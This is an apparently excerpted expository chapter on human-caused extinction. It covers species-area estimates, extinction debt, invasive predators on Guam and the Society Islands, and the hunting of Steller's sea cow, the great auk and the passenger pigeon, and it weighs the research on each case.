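Ecologists often estimate the losses from clearance with the species–area relation, which links the size of a habitat to the number of species in it:

S = cA^z

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c depends on the place and the group of organisms, and the exponent z sets how fast the number of species rises with area. To predict the effect of clearance, an ecologist divides the number of species after it by the number before. The constant c cancels out, which leaves

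share of species remaining = (share of area remaining)^z

Suppose farmers clear 90% of a forest and z is 0.25. The formula predicts that 0.1^0.25, or about 56%, of the species will remain and the other 44% will eventually disappear.

The result depends heavily on z. *Combined impacts of deforestation and wildlife trade on tropical biodiversity*, which covers the forests of Borneo, Sumatra and nearby regions, uses values from 0.18 to 0.35. The table applies that range to different amounts of clearance.

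| Forest cleared | Species lost if z = 0.18 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 16% | 22% |
| 75% | 22% | 29% | 38% |
| 90% | 34% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 56% | 68% | 80% |

In the middle column, clearing the first half of the forest removes only 16% of the species, while the last tenth of the forest still holds 56% of them. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* explains why, citing the ecologists Stuart Pimm and Peter Raven: many species that occur across a large habitat also live in small areas within it. Early clearance therefore leaves most species with somewhere to live, and extinctions increase as the last remnants disappear. Small percentages can still mean many species. About 5,000 bird species live in tropical rainforests, and the formula with z at 0.25 predicts that clearing half of that forest would eliminate about 800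 of them.

These are losses from that forest alone, so they count as global extinctions only for species that lived nowhere else.

### Extinction debt

The species–area formula does not predict when species will disappear. *Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* distinguishes species that disappear as soon as people clear the land, because they lived only in the cleared part, from those that disappear later, which are called the extinction debt.

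For example, if loggers clear 90% of a forest with 1,000 species that live nowhere else, the formula predicts that about 440 of them will eventually die out. If 100 species lived only in the cleared part, they die out at once, and the other 340 or so are part of the debt. A tree may stand for centuries after the animals that spread its seeds have gone, and a bird species may go on breeding in a patch that holds ten pairs. But such a small population can die out after a storm, an outbreak of disease or a few years in which most of the chicks are male, and if the next patch is too far away, no birds arrive to replace it. People can prevent some of these extinctions if they let the forest grow back or reconnect the patches in time.

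The delay makes the formula hard to test. *Improving extinction projections across scales and habitats using the countryside species-area relationship* acknowledges a mismatch between the extinctions the formula predicts and those biologists record. Defenders of the formula can always say that the missing extinctions are still to come, and unless they also say when, no count of surviving species can prove the prediction wrong.

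### Whether the relation overstates losses

The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that the species–area method always overestimates extinctions. Researchers build a species–area curve by surveying larger and larger areas and adding each species when they first find it. To predict extinctions, they read the curve backwards, as if each species disappeared when the habitat shrank back to the size at which it was first found. But surveyors need to find only one individual to record a species, which goes extinct only when every individual is gone. If a bird lives in five of a forest's ten districts, surveyors can record it by reaching any of the five, while loggers have to clear all five to wipe it out. He and Hubbell proposed counting only the species that live entirely within the cleared area.

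*On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* disputes He and Hubbell's claim that reading the species-area curve backwards always overestimates extinctions. Over large regions, species occupy continuous blocks of land rather than scattered points, so the shape of the clearance matters. Reading the curve backwards corresponds to clearing a region from its edges inwards, while He and Hubbell's count corresponds to clearing it from the middle outwards. In the models, the backward reading gave higher losses for some arrangements of ranges and lower losses for others. In real data on large regions, clearing from the edges removed more species. He and Hubbell's warning about overestimates therefore holds for some patterns of clearance, but not as a general rule.

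The basic formula also treats cleared land as empty, although some forest species can live in plantations, gardens or pasture with scattered trees. The "countryside" version of the relation accounts for how well each group of species can use each type of land. This should lower the predicted losses for adaptable species, but it makes little difference for a snail that needs fast water over bare rock.

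The formula is thus a rough guide to how many species a region may eventually lose, but not to which ones. Which species it loses depends mostly on how much of each one's range people convert.

### Range size

The extinct snail *Gyrotoma lewisii* lived around Fort William Shoals, which a single dam flooded to form the Lay Lake reservoir. *Goniobasis impressa*, also extinct, had a much longer range of about 120 kilometres of river, from just below what is now the Neely Henry Dam down into Lay Lake, according to FWGNA. But its whole range was on the main river, which was dammed in several places.

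The tulotoma, a large snail with a knobbly shell, had a wider range, which included the lower parts of several tributaries. Recent reports had described it as extinct or down to one or two colonies when Hershler, Pierson and Krotzer searched for it in 1988 and 1989. Pierson and Krotzer worked for Alabama Power, the company that ran the dams. The team visited 78 sites, examined 54 closely and found living tulotomas in five areas. Four were creeks, and the fifth was a free-flowing stretch of the Coosa below Jordan Dam, with tens of thousands of snails. The reservoirs had destroyed most of the tulotoma's range and fragmented the rest.

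A snail's range strongly affects its chance of surviving dams. Reservoirs cover 44% of the main rivers in the Alabama system. If they were scattered at random, a snail confined to one shoal would have a 44% chance of losing it, while a snail with five separate shoals would have a less than 2% chance (0.44^5) of losing them all. The real odds were worse for species whose shoals lay close together, because one reservoir floods a whole run of neighbouring shoals, as happened to *Goniobasis impressa*. Living in a second river therefore protects a species much more than living on a second shoal in the same river. Outdoor Alabama's *Alabama Pebblesnails* lists two related snails, one known only from the Coosa and now extinct, the other rediscovered in the neighbouring Cahaba, which has far fewer dams.

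Clearing only part of a species' range can also drive it extinct. Some forest still stands at Murici, yet both birds are gone, probably because the remaining patches were too small, too isolated and too heavily logged to support them. A population needs enough connected habitat to replace its losses. The treehunter was known from only two sites, so losing either one would have put its survival at risk.

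In both countries, the species' growing rarity gave the people converting the land no reason to stop, because what they earned from sugarcane or the power they generated didn't depend on the treehunters or snails. Species survived where builders and planters had left enough habitat, and in some places because other people intervened. Ó Foighil and colleagues report that better water management and pollution control have helped the surviving molluscs to spread in the undammed parts of the Mobile basin. In 2006 the Alabama Aquatic Biodiversity Center began breeding molluscs in captivity to return them to the rivers.

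## Island species lost to introduced animals

An introduced predator can wipe out a species whose habitat is intact and which nobody hunts. On islands this has happened so often that invasive species rank ahead of every other recorded cause of extinction. Clearing land and hunting take continued effort from people, but rats breed and spread on their own once they have been introduced.

A few introduced species account for much of the damage. In the 2016 Red List, Smith counted 95 extinctions in which rats played a part and 73 in which cats did. The rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the south-eastern United States, came third with 43, ahead of goats (25) and pigs (22). These counts overlap because rats and cats often reached the same islands. Many of the extinct species were also hunted or lost habitat.

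### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake is a slender, nocturnal climber from Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands. It reached Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, by accident. Rodda, Fritts and Conry (1992), in *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake*, used scale counts and transport records to trace Guam's snakes to the Admiralty Islands, about 1,500 kilometres to the south. The snake probably arrived around 1949 with salvaged military equipment shipped from those islands after the Second World War. All the Guam snakes that geneticists later tested had the same mitochondrial DNA, which suggests they descend from one female.

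By the late 1960s the snake had reached every part of the island, but few people noticed, because it hides by day and was still scarce in many places. Its numbers in each area peaked a decade or more after it arrived. Biologists estimate that Guam had about two million snakes by the early 1980s. To grow from two snakes to two million takes about 20 doublings, so the population must have doubled roughly every 21 months for 35 years. At one site in 1985, Rodda and colleagues estimated a density of around 100 snakes per hectare, compared with the two per hectare that would be normal for a large snake.

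Guam had 12 native forest birds. Ten disappeared from the wild there, and the other two became much rarer. According to Island Conservation (2026), an organisation that removes invasive animals from islands, six of the ten are gone only from Guam. One species and one subspecies are extinct everywhere, and another species and subspecies are extinct in the wild. Smith links the brown tree snake to seven species that are Extinct or Extinct in the Wild. That total may include some of the island's lizards and bats, or birds that other specialists class as subspecies.

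For years nobody knew why the birds were vanishing, and researchers found that neither disease nor pesticides explained the pattern. Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, then showed that the birds' ranges had shrunk as the snake's range grew. A disease might have spread across the island in the same way, but Savidge also set out funnel traps baited with birds. Snakes attacked the bait at an exceptionally high rate where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never where bird numbers were stable, which disease could not explain. Nobody had previously identified a snake as the cause of an extinction.

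By then it was too late to save most of Guam's birds. The US government has since spent millions of dollars a year inspecting cargo that leaves Guam, which protects other islands from the snakes but does not help the birds on Guam. In trials, dogs and their handlers found 60–90% of the snakes that testers had hidden in the cargo.

### The rosy wolfsnail and the Pacific tree snails

Governments released the rosy wolfsnail to control the giant African snail, another introduced species, which eats crops. The giant African snail arrived in Hawaii in 1936, and estimates of its density in wet lowlands on Oahu reached 60–80 snails per square metre. According to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, the search for a predator began in 1947 and involved Hawaii's Board of Agriculture and Forestry, the sugar planters' association and a board of the US National Research Council.

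*Negative impacts of invasive predators used as biological control agents* (Gerlach, Barker and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Board of Agriculture and Forestry released 616 wolfsnails at three sites on Oahu in 1955. Within three years, collectors had gathered 12,000 of their descendants to stock the rest of Oahu, other Hawaiian islands and places abroad. Mollusc specialists warned from the start that the wolfsnail would also eat native snails, and by 1969 one had called the results an ecological disaster. But releases continued until 1993, when someone introduced the snail to Futuna despite a ban. If officials tested the wolfsnail at all before releasing it, they often checked only whether it would eat the pest they wanted to control.

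Someone brought the giant African snail to Tahiti, in French Polynesia, in 1967 to breed it for food. It soon spread to neighbouring Moorea, where residents once removed two wheelbarrow-loads from the walls of one house. The South Pacific Commission, a regional body, recommended the wolfsnail to control it. According to Espèces envahissantes outre-mer's *Euglandina rosea*, the agriculture ministry released the wolfsnail on Tahiti in 1974. On 16 March 1977, it was introduced to an orange plantation on Moorea with the approval of two government agricultural services.

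Moorea was also home to seven species of *Partula*, small tree snails that biologists had studied for decades because they showed how new species form. Clarke, Murray and Johnson put four *Partula* in a plastic lunch box with one wolfsnail, which ate them all within 24 hours (*The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control*, 1984). In the field, the wolfsnail was advancing about 1.2 kilometres a year. Using maps of the snails' ranges, Clarke and colleagues predicted that nearly all of Moorea's *Partula* would be gone by 1986 or 1987. Surveyors found none alive in 1987, although a few later turned up.

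Coote and Loève (2003), in *From 61 species to five*, compiled estimated dates for all the main islands of the group, the Society Islands.

| Island | Area (km²) | *Partula* species | Wolfsnail arrived | *Partula* gone from the wild | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bora Bora | 30 | 1 | 1986 | 1987 | 1 |
| Huahine | 75 | 3 | 1992 | 1997 | 5 |
| Tahaa | 90 | 6 | 1986 | 1992 | 6 |
| Moorea | 142 | 7 | 1977 | 1987 | 10 |
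| Raiatea | 171 | 33 | 1986 | 1998 | 12 |
| Tahiti | 1,045 | 8 | 1975 | Four species left in 2001 | – |

The dates are rough, and the one for Tahiti is a year later than the ministry's release, but the snails lasted longer on larger islands, as would be expected if the main limit was how fast the predator could crawl. Moorea is about 12 kilometres across, which would take ten years to cross at 1.2 kilometres a year. Tahiti is much larger and has high mountains. Wolfsnails don't persist where the temperature falls below 10 °C, so they have no permanent populations above roughly 1,000–1,200 metres, where many of the surviving tree snails live.

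Coote and Loève concluded that 56 of the Society Islands' 61 tree snail species had died out in the wild, counting three species from a related genus. Gerlach and colleagues attribute 30 extinctions there to the wolfsnail. Their figure is lower probably in part because taxonomists have since merged some of the species. They also cite an estimate of 134 extinctions worldwide, three times the number in Smith's count. Smith's count is likely too low, since most molluscs remain unassessed.

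The wolfsnail's share of the losses is harder to establish in Hawaii. The islands had more than 750 native land snail species found nowhere else, of which about 290 remain. Rats, shell collectors and forest clearance had already reduced many of them before the wolfsnail arrived in 1955. Tree snails declined quickly after that. *Tracking Behavior in the Snail Euglandina rosea* (Holland, Chock and colleagues, 2012) reported the first evidence, from laboratory trials, that the wolfsnail prefers native Hawaiian snails to the pest it was introduced to control.

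A reintroduction on Moorea came close to being an experiment, and its result supports the claim that wolfsnails caused the loss of *Partula* snails. Conservationists returned captive-bred *Partula* to a plot behind a predator-proof barrier. When the barrier failed, wolfsnails got in and the whole population disappeared.

The programme doesn't seem to have achieved its purpose either. Giant African snails became scarcer on Moorea after 1978, but they also declined in valleys the wolfsnail had not reached, and on Huahine more than a decade before it arrived. Disease is one possible explanation. Gerlach and colleagues found no good evidence that the wolfsnail had controlled the pest anywhere.

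### The island share of extinctions

Guam and Moorea are extreme cases of a common pattern. The review *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026) reports that around 75% of IUCN-documented extinctions were of species found only on islands. That is higher than the 65% in Saban and Wiens's set of 912 species, perhaps because the two counts cover different groups. Neither figure measures the effect of introduced animals alone, since people also hunted and cleared forests on islands.

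Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, has lost 80% of its native mammals and lizards, and Rodrigues, near Mauritius, has lost all the reptiles that lived nowhere else. Hawaii has lost about 70% of its native land birds, by the review's estimate. *Human impacts rewrite the rules of island biodiversity around the globe*, the University of Birmingham's announcement of the review, overstates that loss as almost all of Hawaii's endemic birds.

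Species counts can hide these losses. Hawaii now has more than 1,400 introduced plant species growing wild, about as many as its original flora, and many islands have more species today than before people arrived. But the introduced species are mostly widespread elsewhere, so they do not offset a global extinction. The record of extinctions is also incomplete, even for birds, the best-studied group. Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate that people have caused more than 750 unrecorded island bird extinctions, in addition to the roughly 500 known.

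### Why the prey do not recover

The usual explanation for these losses, that island species evolved without predators, may be too simple. Matthews and colleagues report that people have wiped out at least 59 species of hawks, owls and other birds of prey that lived only on islands. Some islands that look free of native predators today therefore once had them. A bird that can escape a hawk by day may still be helpless against a snake that climbs to its nest at night.

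The wolfsnail also reached Mauritius, Réunion and other islands in the Indian Ocean, but nobody has clearly shown that it caused native snails to decline there. Those snails evolved alongside native predatory molluscs, have some defensive behaviour and breed quickly. Many Pacific tree snails lack such defences and breed slowly. One *Partula* species produces 16–18 young a year, while *Extinction accounts* reports that a single wolfsnail eats some 45–52 snails the size of these young, which is about as many as three adults produce in a year.

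A predator that depends on one kind of prey will usually run short of food before it has eaten them all. Suppose cats reach an island with 1,000 ground-nesting birds. The birds can add 20% to their number each year, but at first the cats eat 30%. If the cats have no other food, their numbers fall in proportion to the birds'. By the time 667 birds remain, a third of the cats have starved and the rest eat only 20% of the birds each year. The birds can replace that many, so the decline stops.

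If the island also has plenty of rabbits, the cats stay as numerous as before and go on taking 30% of the birds each year, however few birds remain. The birds decline by 10% a year, and after about 66 years none are left. The same arithmetic applies to fishing crews who accidentally catch a rare animal while making their living from a common one.

Savidge found that Guam's introduced snake stayed numerous while it exterminated more vulnerable prey because it could also eat the island's abundant small reptiles. The collapse of the birds did affect the snakes, which grew thinner across the island in the early 1980s and by the mid-1990s had fallen to about half their peak density. But people had also introduced rats, mice, a shrew and a skink, which helped to feed the remaining snakes.

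In 2017, surveyors on Bora Bora, Huahine and Tahaa found only old shells of the predatory wolfsnail. It seems to have died out there years after the *Partula* tree snails did, even though it eats most kinds of snail and so did not depend on *Partula*.

### Intent and responsibility

The brown tree snake is easier to classify because people carried it by accident while shipping equipment and didn't know what it would do. The birds' deaths were a side effect of shipping, which fits the indifference model. The same is true of most rat introductions. Settlers often introduced cats, goats and pigs on purpose, but they wanted mousers and meat, and the extinctions didn't help them get either.

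The wolfsnail comes closer to deliberate killing, because agriculture departments released it to kill snails. Their use of it against the giant African snail was persecution, with a predator instead of poison. The deaths of *Partula* tree snails were by-product killing, because the departments gained nothing from them. On Huahine, village women made jewellery from the shells of two *Partula* species, and many lost their livelihoods when the snails disappeared.

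Unlike the shippers, the departments had been warned, and those that released the wolfsnail after 1969 could have read about the damage in Hawaii. They could have prevented the extinctions by not introducing it. In 1984 Clarke and colleagues saw no hope of stopping the wolfsnail on the islands where it was established. They and several zoos instead took live *Partula* into captivity, and by 2003 collections in Europe and North America held 15 of the original 61 species.

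## The passenger pigeon, great auk and Steller's sea cow

The officials who released the wolfsnail had no use for the tree snails it ate, whereas hunters killed Steller's sea cow, the great auk and the passenger pigeon for their meat, fat and feathers, and the auk also for display in collections. The three species are the standard examples of extinction by hunting. But some biologists argue that something else caused much of the decline of the sea cow and the pigeon, and whether they are right affects which motive each extinction is evidence for.

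### Steller's sea cow

In November 1741 a Russian ship under the explorer Vitus Bering ran aground on an uninhabited island east of Kamchatka. Scurvy killed 32 of its 77 men, including Bering, during the voyage and the winter that followed. The survivors lived on sea otters and seals until June 1742, when they began to harpoon Steller's sea cows, which grazed on kelp just off the beach. The ship's naturalist, Georg Steller, wrote the only scientific description of the species from life. It was a relative of the dugong and the manatee, but it grew to about eight metres and ten tonnes, and it could neither dive nor swim fast. Gibson writes in *De bestis marinis* that one animal fed the whole crew for more than a fortnight.

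Sea cows once lived along the Pacific coast from Japan to Mexico. By 1741 the only known herds were in the Commander Islands, around Bering Island and Copper Island. People had settled most of the coasts where the sea cow had vanished, but not the Commanders, which suggests that earlier hunters contributed to its disappearance. *Steller's sea cow genome suggests this species began going extinct* puts the start of the decline before people reached the region, and reports that the last herd had about as little genetic diversity as the last woolly mammoths. But *Steller's sea cow uncertain history illustrates importance of ecological context* points out that deep channels had probably always cut the Commander Islands herd off from the rest. A small, isolated herd would have had low diversity regardless of what happened to sea cows elsewhere.

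Bering's men brought home 700–900 sea otter skins. A prime skin sold for 80–100 rubles at Kyakhta, on the border with China, when Steller earned 680 rubles a year. A fur-hunting ship left for Bering Island in 1743, and at least 25 voyages to the Commander Islands had followed by 1779. Most crews wintered there, living on sea cows, before sailing on to the Aleutian Islands with a stock of the meat. They had come for furs, but the sea cows made the voyages affordable, because the crews would otherwise have needed flour and beef brought overland from Siberia.

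The hunting was very wasteful. Fur hunters spread out over the island in groups of two or three, too few to haul in a sea cow, so a man would creep up on one near the shore and spear it. The animal usually swam out to sea to die, and its meat was fit to eat only if the body washed ashore the same day.

Peter Yakovlev, a mining engineer whom the government had sent to look for copper, had to spend the winter of 1754 on Bering Island because there were no sea cows left on Copper Island. The next year he asked the authorities in Kamchatka to ban the spearing so that Bering Island would not lose its sea cows too, but they ignored him. The Natural History Museum's *Steller's sea cow* suggests that the fur traders probably never understood that they could wipe out the species. The crews may not have understood this, but they could hardly have missed that Copper Island had run out of sea cows.

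Hunters killed the last recorded sea cow in 1768, 27 years after Steller first saw one. The explorer Adolf Erik Nordenskiöld later collected reports that some had survived as late as 1854. Stejneger, in *Contributions to the History of the Commander Islands*, questioned the same witnesses separately and rejected their story, partly because the animal they described spouted water and dived like a whale. A man who wintered on Bering Island in 1772 also left the sea cow out of his list of the island's large sea mammals.

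In *Modelling the extinction of Steller's sea cow*, Turvey and Risley (2006) examined whether hunting alone could have caused the extinction. They combined records of the Russian voyages with the breeding biology of the dugong, and concluded that hunters had killed sea cows at more than seven times the sustainable rate. According to Black (2010), in *Sea Otters, Hunters, and Steller's Sea Cows*, they put the average kill at about 123 a year, while a herd of 1,500, the traditional estimate, could have withstood the loss of only 17 a year.

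These figures imply a growth rate of about 1.1% a year. At that rate, a herd of 1,500 that lost 123 animals a year from 1743 would have disappeared around 1756, twelve years too early. Turvey and Risley therefore inferred that the herd had been larger, at around 2,900, which gives a date of about 1770. Black objects that the figures are estimates based on other estimates. The number killed comes from Stejneger, who called the records of the voyages very defective. But even if hunters killed only half the estimated number, they still killed nearly twice as many as a herd of 2,900 could replace.

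The rival explanation is that the sea cows starved because hunters killed the sea otters. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, which was the sea cows' food, so when hunters remove the otters, the urchins multiply and strip the seabed. *Sea otters, kelp forests, and the extinction of Steller's sea cow* (Estes, Burdin and Doak, 2016) argues that this would have starved the sea cows even if nobody had killed one. Hunters reportedly took 8,226 otters from the Commander Islands, all but 25 of them by 1753. There are no records of the islands' kelp, so Estes and colleagues used the Aleutian Islands as a substitute. Otters collapsed there in the 1990s, probably because killer whales ate them, and kelp density fell tenfold within five to eight years. A similar delay would put the loss of the Commander Islands' kelp at around 1750.

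They then modelled how the sea cows would have responded, using death rates from an Australian bay where dugongs had lost their seagrass. In the model, a population of 1,500 sea cows in 1750 fell to an average of one by 1768, and never more than six were left. Estes and colleagues also argue, against Turvey and Risley, that the presence of fur hunters on the islands does not show how many sea cows they killed.

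An account that Gibson quotes is evidence against the starvation model. A crew that wintered on Bering Island in 1759–60 reported very few sea otters but described sea cows as fairly abundant, and recorded nearly a tonne of fat on one of them. Estes and colleagues calculated that starvation would need to kill 31% of the herd each year to leave a single survivor by 1768. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,500 would have been left when this crew arrived, and they should have been thin. This is only one crew's impression, and the kelp may have disappeared later than the model assumes. Still, hunting looks like the main cause of the extinction, and the loss of kelp may have hastened it.

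The sea cow is a clear case of killing for use if Turvey and Risley are right. But if Estes and colleagues are right, men hunting otters for their skins would have wiped it out as a side effect, as the indifference model predicts, and eating sea cows would have made little difference.

### The great auk

The great auk was a large, flightless seabird that bred on islands across the North Atlantic, from Newfoundland to Scotland and Norway. Its population may have been in the millions. It laid one egg a year and did not replace it if somebody took it. People had eaten great auks since prehistoric times, but intensive hunting began around 1500, when European fishing crews reached the cod grounds off Newfoundland. The great auk's largest known colony was on nearby Funk Island. Memorial University's *Great Auk Exhibit* describes how passing ships stopped there for fresh meat over the next three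 centuries.

Feathers for mattresses and quilts later became more valuable than the meat. By the late 18th century, crews were living on Funk Island all summer to kill the birds. They needed no guns, since an auk on land could not escape a man with a club. The Independent's *Death of a penguin* (2011) cites the historian Jeremy Gaskell's estimate that a few days of this work paid as much as many weeks of cod fishing. ("Penguin" was the sailors' name for the auk, long before anyone used it for the southern birds.)

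George Cartwright, a trapper and trader in the region, warned in a journal entry for July 1785 that the feather crews would reduce the birds "to almost nothing" unless someone stopped them. The entry is reproduced in *The Great Auk* (2014). A law of 1786 made killing the auks punishable by public flogging, but it had little effect because the island was remote, the birds were easy to catch and the demand for feathers was strong. According to *The Independent*, the law would probably have come too late even if officials had enforced it.

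Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, tested whether the species was already declining before the fleets arrived. Later sites in Britain and Scandinavia contain fewer great auk bones, which could reflect a changing climate as well as early hunting. The team compared mitochondrial DNA from 41 birds up to 15,000 years old. Only two had identical sequences, and diversity did not fall as extinction approached, so the researchers found no sign of a long decline. They acknowledge that this kind of DNA would not reveal a rapid crash, whether it began before or after 1500.

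They also simulated how much hunting the species could have withstood over 350 years. The table gives some of the results. Where the team ran a scenario both with and without a fall in natural deaths as the birds became scarce, the table shows the result without that fall.

| Great auks at the start | Birds killed each year | Eggs taken each year | Simulations ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
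| 2 million | 180,000 (9%) | 26,000 | 0% |
| 2 million | 200,000 (10%) | 26,000 | 79% |
| 2 million | 210,000 (10.5%) | 26,000 | 100% |
| 2 million | 210,000 (10.5%) | None | 71% |
| 6 million | 540,000 (9%) | 77,000 | 0% |
| 6 million | 630,000 (10.5%) | 77,000 | 100% |

The outcome changes abruptly between 9% and 10.5% because the number killed stays the same as the population shrinks, as with the hypothetical island pigs.

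Whether hunters killed that many is less certain. Thomas and colleagues point out that 300–400 European ships came to the area every year, and that the crews of two vessels once killed about 1,000 auks in half an hour. At that rate, 400 crews could have killed 200,000 birds a year in half an hour each, though this doesn't show that they did. However, the model's assumptions favoured the auk's survival, because every adult bred successfully every year and chicks survived without their parents. With death rates taken from the razorbill, the auk's closest living relative, a population of two million could withstand losing only about 40,000 birds a year.

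The assumption of a constant kill seems reasonable, even though hunters normally catch less as their prey becomes scarce, because the ships came for cod and would have kept coming however few auks were left. Cats on an island with plenty of rabbits likewise go on eating the last birds. Thomas and colleagues conclude that hunting alone was very likely enough to wipe out the great auk, though they don't claim to have ruled out other causes.

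The last confirmed great auks lived in Iceland, where the population was never large. *Some Aspects of the History of the Great Auk in Iceland* estimates it at hundreds to a few thousand pairs around 1750. In 1830 a volcanic eruption sank their main breeding skerry, and the survivors moved to Eldey, a rock nearer the coast that hunters could reach more easily.

By then the auk was worth more as a specimen than as food. A London auction catalogue had described a stuffed one as extremely rare as early as 1818, and museums and private collectors wanted skins and eggs before the bird died out. In June 1844 a boat's crew strangled a pair on Eldey for a dealer, reportedly for about £9. Only about 80 skins survive, so collectors can't have had much effect on a population of millions. Their money mattered once few birds were left, because no crew would have made a dangerous landing for the meat and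 feathers of two birds.

*Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues, 2006) calls this the anthropogenic Allee effect, in which buyers pay more as a species becomes rarer, so hunting can remain worthwhile down to the last animal. Curators kept the organs of the 1844 pair of great auks in Copenhagen but lost track of the skins. *An 'Aukward' Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) used DNA to look for the skins in museums and matched the male to a specimen in Brussels.

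A few auks may have outlived the Eldey pair. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) compiles 143 historical sightings and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Its model dates the extinction to about 1851 in the north-east Atlantic and 1860 in the north-west, but the margins of error overlap. The IUCN accepts a report from Newfoundland in 1852 as probably genuine.

Few naturalists at the time thought of people as a cause of extinction. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* quotes the American naturalist James Orton, who wondered whether geological upheaval, other animals or the climate had wiped out the auk, and did not mention hunters. Two English naturalists, John Wolley and Alfred Newton, went to Iceland in 1858 hoping to find living auks. Bad weather kept them from reaching Eldey, so they interviewed the men who had hunted there, according to Literary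 Hub's *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction*. Newton became a leading figure in the debate on extinction and later campaigned for laws to protect seabirds.

### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon was probably the most numerous bird in North America, and perhaps in the world. The usual estimate is that there were three to five billion when Europeans arrived. The pigeons ate acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts in the eastern forests and nested in huge colonies. One colony in Wisconsin in 1871 covered about 2,200 square kilometres, and A. W. Schorger, the species' main historian, estimated that it held 136 million birds. Each pair usually raised one chick at a time.

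Trees in a given district produce a heavy crop of nuts only every few years, so passenger pigeon colonies moved from year to year. A colony formed, bred and left within about five weeks. Before the mid-19th century, this limited the damage people could do, because the birds had often gone by the time news of a colony had travelled. Local hunters could also kill far more pigeons than their neighbours could eat before the meat rotted.

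The telegraph and the railways removed both limits. Railway agents and game dealers telegraphed the location of each new colony, and professional hunters arrived by train while the birds were still nesting. They shipped the dead pigeons in barrels, often packed with ice, to cities such as Chicago and New York. The US rail network grew from about 15,000 kilometres in 1850 to 150,000 in 1880, which brought more colonies within reach.

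The hunters sold adults and chicks as cheap meat, feathers for bedding, and live birds to shooting clubs as targets. They caught adults in nets, using grain or a tethered pigeon as bait, and knocked chicks out of the nests with poles or felled the trees. The last great killing was at Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878. A Chicago game dealer put the total at about 1.5 million birds, while a campaigner against the trade claimed a billion, which is not credible. A few large colonies formed in the following years, but by the 1890s people saw only small groups. The last well-documented wild birds died between 1900 and 1902. Martha, the last captive, died at Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914.

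The first laws on pigeon hunting did not help the birds. In 1848 Massachusetts made it an offence to disturb the netters' work. In 1857 a committee of the Ohio senate rejected a proposal to protect the species, arguing that "no ordinary destruction" could reduce its numbers. Several states later banned hunting close to the nests, but they had few wardens, and a colony could form in a remote forest and break up before any of them arrived. Michigan legislators were still discussing a ten-year ban in 1897, when hardly any pigeons were left. In 1900 Congress passed the Lacey Act, which banned shipping illegally killed game between states. Such a law, properly enforced 30 years earlier, might have made a real difference, because the trade depended on railways that crossed state lines.

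Biologists still disagree about how much of the passenger pigeon's decline was due to hunting. The ecologist Enrique Bucher argued in 1992 that forest clearance was the main cause. The flocks needed a heavy nut crop somewhere within reach every year, and as farmers cleared the forest, such crops became fewer and further apart. But the population collapsed within about 30 years, while large areas of forest were still standing. Losing half of the forest might halve the population, or reduce it rather more if the remaining patches were badly placed, but it probably wouldn't eliminate the species so quickly.

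David Blockstein and Harrison Tordoff suggested in 1985 that the disturbance of nesting colonies mattered most in the passenger pigeon's extinction. From the 1870s, hunters found nearly every large colony and killed the chicks or drove the parents away. The species could then die out even if many adults escaped, because almost no young birds were growing up to replace them.

Commercial hunting of passenger pigeons faded once the flocks were too small to cover the hunters' travel costs, but thousands of birds must still have been alive. If commercial hunting had been the only problem, the species should have recovered. It may have failed to because the birds depended on large flocks. If predators around a colony can eat 5,000 chicks in a season, and each pair raises one chick, they take 0.5% of the young from a colony of a million pairs but all of them from a colony of 5,000 pairs. Large flocks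 may also have been better at finding food. The evidence is mostly indirect, though, and there are records of pigeons nesting in small groups and in captivity. People also kept shooting the survivors whenever they saw them, which may have been enough to prevent a recovery.

Geneticists have investigated whether the passenger pigeon's numbers were unstable before commercial hunting began. Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon*, analysed DNA from the toes of museum specimens. For a species that numbered in the billions, the birds had surprisingly little genetic diversity, about as much as expected from a long-term breeding population of 330,000. The researchers inferred that numbers had repeatedly risen and crashed as the climate and the supply of acorns changed, and that commercial hunting may have coincided with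 a natural decline.

Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) came to a different conclusion in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*, using the mitochondrial DNA of 41 birds and the full genomes of four. Repeated crashes should have reduced diversity throughout the genome, but it was very low in some regions and much higher in others. Natural selection can produce this pattern in a very large population. When a useful mutation spreads, the DNA next to it spreads too and replaces the other versions, especially in regions where chromosomes rarely exchange segments. The mitochondrial DNA suggested that the population had been stable for at least 20,000 years. Murray and colleagues proposed that the pigeons had adapted to living in huge numbers and coped badly when they became few, although DNA alone can't show which traits would have put them at a disadvantage.

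The 2017 study better explains the uneven diversity, and it weakens the idea that the species was already declining. Neither study can detect what happened between 1870 and 1900, because that period is too short to leave a clear mark in the genome. Most likely, hunters caused the collapse, forest clearance made it worse, and a need for large flocks stopped the last few thousand birds from recovering.

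### Whether the hunters were hostile

Nearly all of these hunters would have been better off if the species had survived. The evidence is clearest for the sea cow. Once it was gone, the fur companies had to buy flour and beef, and Gibson reports that the number of packhorses travelling to the port of Okhotsk rose from 4,000–5,000 a year in the 1740s and 1750s to 20,000–30,000 in the 1780s and 1790s. Feather merchants and pigeon dealers also lost their supply. That these businesses depended on the animals suggests that hatred was not the usual motive for killing them.

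Nobody planned to wipe out these species, but some people knew the killing could do so. Yakovlev and Cartwright warned of it in writing years before the extinctions, though neither man lived by killing the species he wanted to protect. A hunter who did would have had little reason to hold back, since the next crew could take whatever he spared.

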